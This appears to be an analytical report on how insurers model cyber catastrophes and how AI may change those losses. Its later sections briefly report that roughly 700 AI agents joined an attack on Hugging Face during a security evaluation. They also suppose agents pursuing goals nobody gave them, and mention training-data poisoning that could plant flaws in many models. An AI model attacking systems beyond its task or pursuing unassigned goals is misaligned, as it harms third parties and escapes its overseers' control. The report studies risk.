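Lloyd's describes the severe version as self-replicating ransomware that infects large volumes of hardware, which makes it more like Bashe than a corrupted payment update. Yet the same Cambridge centre estimated losses of $193bn for the worst version of Bashe, about a fiftieth of $9trn. Part of the gap exists because the Bashe figure covers business losses, while the 2023 figure covers five years of lost GDP, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

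### Two readings of the same probability

Lloyd's presents these probabilities as chances over five years but labels them 1 in 30, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 years. The probabilities for extreme weather have the same conflict.

| | If the percentages are annual | If they cover five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the major version within five years | 16% | 3.32% |
| Return period of the major version | 30 years | about 150 years |
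| Chance of any version within five years | 18% | 3.94% |
| Expected loss per year | about $140bn | about $28bn |

The return periods and Lloyd's use of "average annual loss" favour the annual reading, but that reading is hard to reconcile with what insurers charge. Worldwide cyber premiums were about $9bn in 2022. If insurers paid 10% of the loss, a share within the range of Lloyd's earlier cyber studies, this scenario alone would cost them $14bn in an average year on the annual reading, more than their entire cyber premium income. On the five-year reading it would cost them $2.8bn a year, just under a third of that income. If the annual probabilities are right, either insurers were charging far too little or they would pay much less than 10% of so large a loss.

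### What past events cost

*Rewriting History* (2026), by Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, lists past losses that can be compared with these estimates. It covers 24 events since 1998 that had many victims and cost at least $800m each in 2025 dollars. WannaCry is listed at $4bn, half of CyRiM's figure. For NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in 2017, the paper uses the White House's estimate of $10bn, although researchers at RAND gave a range of $3bn to $57bn. Its figures for two failures at single suppliers in 2024 are much smaller: $1.6bn for Change Healthcare and $1bn for CDK, whose customers are car dealers.

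The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 comes closest to the corrupted update in the payment scenario, though it was accidental. The security company sent out a faulty update that disrupted computer systems worldwide. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that Parametrix, which insures companies against outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4bn at Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft. Cyence's best estimate was $1.7bn. Johansmeyer prefers the lower figure, partly because insurers suggested that the economic loss was not far above the insured loss. That is weak evidence, since insurers mainly see their own customers' losses.

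Insurers were expected to bear only a small share of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance and would cost insurers between $300m and $1bn. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a wait of 4 to 12 hours, which gave many companies time to fix their systems first. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) reported that Parametrix put the Fortune 500's insured loss at $540m to $1.08bn, which is 10% to 20% of Parametrix's estimate of their economic loss.

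These results are close to Cyence's 2017 scenario of a large cloud failure, which estimated a $4.6bn economic loss and a $620m insured loss. The match is partly luck, because the causes differ and the insurance market had grown a great deal by 2024, but it suggests the milder estimate was about the right size. No event of the past 15 years has come near the extreme estimate of $53bn.

In 2025 dollars, Johansmeyer puts the losses from two older email worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), at about $73bn each, not far below the mildest version of Bashe. But these figures, like the $40bn for a worm called Klez, are based on estimates by Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. The three worms make up more than half of all the losses in the record. Johansmeyer acknowledges problems with the data, and describes the choice of a figure for the 1998 Chernobyl virus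 as "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

### Whether the worst is still to come

Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, argues that the historical record rules out anything like $3.5trn as a sensible basis for planning. Johansmeyer says the scenario "strains credulity" because it would cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years together, and more than 80% as much as 23 years of natural disasters.

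That comparison is somewhat unfair to Lloyd's, whose $3.5trn figure includes five years of knock-on effects on GDP. In the mildest grid scenario, such effects made the GDP loss four times the direct loss. Dividing $3.5trn by four to adjust for this leaves about $900bn, which is still two and a half times the roughly $350bn that *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) gives for all cyber catastrophes since 1998.

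How cyber losses compare with natural disaster losses depends on the disaster total used. The same slides put the cost of natural disasters in 2024 alone at $635.8bn, well above the total for the whole cyber record, whereas *Rewriting History* uses $320bn, slightly below that total.

Johansmeyer argues that the difference arises because people can usually reverse cyber damage without rebuilding anything. A cyber attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. The argument is good for attacks that make systems unavailable, but weaker for the extreme payment scenario, in which the attackers corrupt the records and backups that a bank would use to recover.

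NotPetya came close to showing what that might mean. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, at a cost of up to $300m. It could recover crucial data only because a power cut at an office in Nigeria had protected one copy of the directory its network relied on.

CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* goes further than Johansmeyer and holds that no catastrophic cyber attack has ever happened. But its definition requires casualties and physical destruction, so it excludes purely financial disasters of any size.

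Modellers reply that the worst events are rare and haven't happened yet. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $400m to $1.5bn, possibly the largest in the history of cyber insurance. That was 3% to 10% of annual premiums, and CyberCube said it was far smaller than the losses in the extreme scenarios modellers were using. Lloyd's also notes that its scenario has never occurred at any of its three levels of severity.

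The modellers' 3.94% probability is compatible with the absence of a payment catastrophe from 1998 to 2024. If 3.94% is the annual chance, the chance of seeing none in that period was about one in three. If it is the five-year chance, the chance of seeing none was about 80%. The record doesn't establish that the loss would really reach trillions, however. For comparison, recorded cyber catastrophes have cost about $13bn a year on average, and the payment scenario alone would add an expected $140bn a year if 3.94% is the annual chance, or $28bn if it is the five-year chance.

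Both sides have a commercial interest. Johansmeyer brokers some cyber reinsurance and argues that exaggerated fears of cyber war keep capital out of the market. Lloyd's advises companies to respond to the scenario by buying insurance, among other measures, and its market takes more than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums. But in *Cyber attack*, its guide to the role of insurance in the scenario, Lloyd's expects insurers to increasingly exclude war and systemic risk, with customers buying that cover back separately where insurers will offer it. A company that bought an ordinary cyber policy because of the payment scenario might therefore find that the policy excludes such an event.

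## What AI changes in the models

The models behind the published figures for the grid, cloud and payment scenarios do not include AI as a variable. They have no input for how much of an attack software can carry out by itself, or for how many firms depend on the same AI model, so any estimate of AI's effect on the losses is an inference. AI could plausibly make attacks more frequent, tie more firms to one supplier or make separate firms fail in the same way. It could also help defenders repair their systems sooner.

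### Cheaper attacks

AI now finds large numbers of the software flaws that attackers exploit. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its usual number. AI can also speed up skilled work. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took just over ten minutes to reverse-engineer a program, which would take a human expert about 12 hours.

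These gains should make attacks more frequent, although they would ease only some of the limits on the attackers in *Business Blackout*. The same gains could also make each attack more expensive for its victims. In Cyence's operating-system scenario, the loss depended on how many networks criminals had time to search by hand. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, could search many networks at once, which would raise the loss even if operating-system flaws were found no more often.

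How soon criminals benefit depends on which models they can get. Developers restrict access to their strongest models or add safeguards, but the Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, may trail them by only four to eight months. The Bank, which finalised its assessment in June, also cautioned that the Institute's tests involved no active defenders, so they didn't show that AI could reliably attack a well-defended target. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. One break-in isn't enough to estimate a probability for a catastrophe model, but it makes the Bank's caveat harder to rely on.

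### Shared providers and shared mistakes

If thousands of firms run their customer service on one company's AI model and the model goes down, their insurer has much the same problem as in *Counting the cost*. The insurer could adapt a cloud model to estimate the loss if it knew which policyholders used the service. The Bank of England notes that firms may also come to rely on a handful of AI companies to find and fix their security flaws. An outage at one of those companies would weaken the defences of all its customers at once, possibly in the middle of an attack.

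Other shared weaknesses don't involve an outage. Lloyd's *Generative AI* (2024) describes how coding assistants could write the same flaw into many firms' software, and someone who tampered with widely used training data could plant a weakness in many models. It also gives the example of insurers that use similar language models to assess risks and unknowingly make the same mistakes.

Even a weak tendency for firms to fail together matters a great deal to an insurer. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms, independent claims averaged 100 a year with a standard deviation of about 10. If the firms' use of similar AI agents gave any two firms' claims a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always claim together, the average would stay at 100. But the variance would grow by a factor of 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, which would raise the standard deviation to about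 100.

If that correlation came from small shared mistakes every year, the insurer would soon notice it. But a once-in-a-century failure that hit about one firm in nine would produce the same correlation, and the claims would look independent in nearly all other years.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the market's managing agents, received 39 responses to its *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026). Firms were less concerned about "herding" in their own use of AI than about data privacy or cybersecurity. The Association thought this plausibly reflected how little firms use AI in their core decisions, and warned that losses or errors could become correlated if common vendor models came to dominate.

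### Repairs that cause outages

AI can also reduce losses. In Cyence's scenario of an operating-system flaw, victims are slow to notice the thefts, and the first patch is incomplete. If AI helped them find the flaw in the first week and test the patch properly, they would avoid much of the loss.

But every repair changes a working system. A firm has to confirm that a flaw is real, find which of its systems contain it, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it, and rushing any of these steps can cause an outage. The Bank of England expects much more frequent patching in all three of its indicative scenarios for AI and cyber risk. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers but work under constant strain. In the middle case, large firms cope, but trouble at smaller shared suppliers spreads to many customers at once. In the worst case, unfixed flaws pile up, and attackers exploit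 the same ones at several firms before anyone has tested a patch.

Within a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The cluster is therefore poor evidence of correlated failure, but the agency's outage is a real example of a defensive measure going wrong.

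### Changing the 2023 probabilities

Of the three scenarios, only the payment scenario has published probabilities for the attack itself, so it is the easiest to adjust for AI. The table is only an illustration, and its changes are arbitrary. The calculation uses the loss of about $9trn implied for the severe version and starts from $138bn, which Lloyd's rounds to $140bn.

| Change | Chance of any version | Expected loss | Conditional loss |
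|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94% | $138bn | $3.5trn |
| Every probability doubles | 7.88% | $276bn | $3.5trn |
| Only the extreme version's probability doubles | 4.06% | $157bn | $3.9trn |
| Only the major version's probability doubles | 7.26% | $211bn | $2.9trn |
| Every probability doubles and every loss falls by a quarter | 7.88% | $207bn | $2.6trn |

If Lloyd's decided that AI had made the attack twice as likely and doubled every probability, the expected loss would double but the $3.5trn headline figure would stay the same.

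If AI doubled the probability of only the extreme version, the expected loss would rise by about $19bn and the headline figure, which is the average loss if the attack happens, would rise to about $3.9trn. If AI instead doubled the probability of only the major version, the mildest, the expected loss would rise by $73bn but the headline figure would fall to $2.9trn. Better defences could also hide an increase in risk. If every probability doubled, defences would have to halve every loss to keep the expected loss unchanged. Cutting losses by only a quarter would lower the headline figure to $2.6trn, even though the expected loss would still be higher than before.

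### What Lloyd's has said about AI

In *Generative AI* (March 2024), Lloyd's expected AI to affect small losses more than catastrophes. Criminals usually want to keep an attack contained so that they can make money without attracting intelligence agencies' attention. Most cyber catastrophes happen because the controls meant to contain an attack fail, as WannaCry's did. AI would let criminals attack more firms, but it would also help them build better controls. Lloyd's concluded that catastrophes of this kind would become moderately more frequent, and that small losses would grow for 12 to 24 months before defences caught up. It was less sure about attacks by states, which may want indiscriminate damage.

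Lloyd's rated AI's potential impact on four drivers of cyber risk. Finding vulnerabilities scored highest, followed by planning campaigns, and evading the police scored lowest. The ratings for single points of failure are inconsistent. A summary table lists the evidence as low and the potential impact as medium to high, but the detailed discussion gives them as medium and very high. The difference matters because single points of failure are the driver most closely tied to accumulation.

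Lloyd's also thought a sharp rise in catastrophe risk very unlikely without "massive improvements in AI effectiveness", which it considered improbable under the industry's oversight at the time. That assumption no longer looks safe. The forecast covered the 24 months to March 2026, and by July the Bank of England was describing AI progress as faster than many experts had expected. The Bank's account of cyber threats showed no sign of the plateau.

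*Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber prices "Marginal" and their direction "Rapid Weakening" in its second-quarter market message. Rachel Turk of Lloyd's said that prices were under pressure even without considering AI, and that insurers could interpret catastrophe assumptions very differently because they had no history of catastrophe losses. Lloyd's was also refreshing its mandatory cyber disaster scenarios, but the message included no revised probabilities for them.

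The Lloyd's Market Association had no claims data on losses from AI, so it ran an opinion survey in mid-2025. It asked whether customers were already using AI in ways that could cause claims, how well they managed the risk and how large the losses might be. The 144 respondents were from managing agents, and 94% were underwriters. The Association published the results in January 2026, and CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* reports them.

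| Type of insurance | How AI causes the loss | Underwriters' view |
|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | Wrong advice or service to clients | Highest potential impact, because professional firms already use AI widely |
| Cyber | A malfunction takes systems down | Plausible, but good risk management could limit it |
| Product recall | Use of AI in design and manufacturing | Low today, likely to grow |
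| Accident and health | Self-driving vehicles | Plausible, with disagreement about severity |

Overall concern was moderate. The survey can't show how large the losses would be. The market has only about 50 managing agents, so many respondents probably worked for the same firms, and their answers are less independent than the number of respondents suggests. They also answered before the advances of 2026.

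The most useful result may be that professional indemnity came first. If one faulty model gave bad advice to the clients of a thousand accountants, no system would crash, and cyber policies might not cover the losses. An insurer that looked for accumulation only among its cyber policies could miss this risk.

### The regulator's stress test

The 2026 stress test of British general insurers included a cyber event in which AI played a small part. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran the exercise live in May and released new details as the fictional crisis developed. CyberCube's *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center* followed the scenario, in which an attacker uses AI to deceive people at a software company and then hides ransomware in an update sent to manufacturers. Some factories lose their systems, and others shut down as a precaution.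 By the second week, shortages are interrupting business in sectors such as energy, retail and construction.

The attacker uses AI to get into the software company, but AI has no separate effect on the loss. The regulator told insurers how long to assume some manufacturers would be offline, and that interruption would cost the same if a person had carried out the deception. It was unclear whether policies would pay factories that shut down without being infected, and CyberCube treated this as a question of policy wording as much as modelling.

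Twenty-five large insurers, including the Lloyd's market, took part in the stress test, and none fell below its required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). Losses from the cyber event were comparatively modest before reinsurance but within the range of the natural catastrophes after it, which suggests reinsurers covered a smaller share of the cyber losses. The pattern was similar in the regulator's 2022 test, where insurers passed on 52% to 57% of their losses in the cyber scenarios and 77% in the British storms and floods, according to Intelligent Insurer's *UK insurers set to survive any nat cat onslaught if reinsurance holds*.

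Insurers working from the same cyber scenario produced considerably different loss estimates. They relied heavily on judgement, and several had trouble finding out what technology their customers and suppliers used. An insurer that can't find out which software a customer depends on is unlikely to know which AI models that customer's suppliers use.

Regulators are now preparing tests that give AI a larger role. The Bank of England will include advanced AI in its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how authorities would handle several AI incidents at once. In October, G7 finance ministers approved exercises on AI attacks against banks, with scenarios that closely resemble insurers' cyber catastrophes, as Sellers (2026) noted in *G7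 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*.

These exercises show that officials take the risk seriously, but they don't show how likely it is. They focus on whether banks and authorities can respond rather than on what insurers would pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029.

### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

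Defenders currently have some advantages. Developers gave trusted organisations early access to their strongest models, and the latest models can be too expensive for poorer criminals to use at scale. A software company can repair a flaw once for all its customers, while an attacker still has to break into those customers' systems. But an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, and many firms run old systems that are difficult to patch. The Bank of England did not say which side would gain more, and it expected the barriers to misuse to delay it rather than prevent it.

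Insurers are competing to sell more cyber cover at lower prices, but this is weak evidence that they don't expect a jump in losses. Prices also fall when a lot of capital is available to back insurance, and most years' results don't include a catastrophe that happens once in decades. Lloyd's treated the fall in prices as a reason for caution.

Catastrophe bonds pass insurers' largest losses to investors, who typically lose money only when losses exceed a high threshold. If AI mainly produced more small and medium-sized attacks, as Lloyd's expected in 2024, insurers would pay more claims while investors in cyber bonds lost little or nothing. Investors could therefore keep buying the bonds even if ordinary cybercrime rose sharply. Their willingness to buy would be better evidence of the risk of shared failures, but the bonds' price would still depend on models with the same gaps in their data.

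### Outside the scenarios

All the main scenarios begin with a deliberate attack by people. An AI agent could cause the same outage by doing a job badly or by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were taking part in a test, not working for a criminal gang. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* cites recent incidents that illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

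*Business Blackout* assesses its attackers by considering who has a motive and who fears retaliation. Modellers can't use that method to estimate how often autonomous AI would cause a loss. Claims could be difficult too, because some policy terms depend on whether an act was malicious. Lloyd's set autonomous AI aside in its 2024 report because it had too little information about the risk, even qualitative information.

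The scenarios' treatment of recovery is another weakness. In the cloud scenario, the best-prepared customers are running again after 55 hours, whatever the attacker does in the meantime. An attacker who watched the repair and set off a second fault in the corrected software could restart the recovery and double the outage to 110 hours. The payment scenario allows for successive breaches, but its public figures don't show how much of the loss comes from them. AI makes a fixed timetable less realistic because the latest AI models are better at long tasks and at recovering from their own mistakes.

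Insured loss and GDP@Risk both understate the largest harms. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists excessive maximum losses among the main reasons why generative AI is hard to insure. Policy limits cap what insurers pay, so beyond a certain point a worse catastrophe adds little to the insured loss. GDP@Risk also has a ceiling, because it counts only five years of output. The payment attack's $3.5trn is around half a percent of world output over that period, so a catastrophe that permanently ended all production would register as only about 200 times as bad. GDP@Risk would count deaths only through the resulting loss of output.
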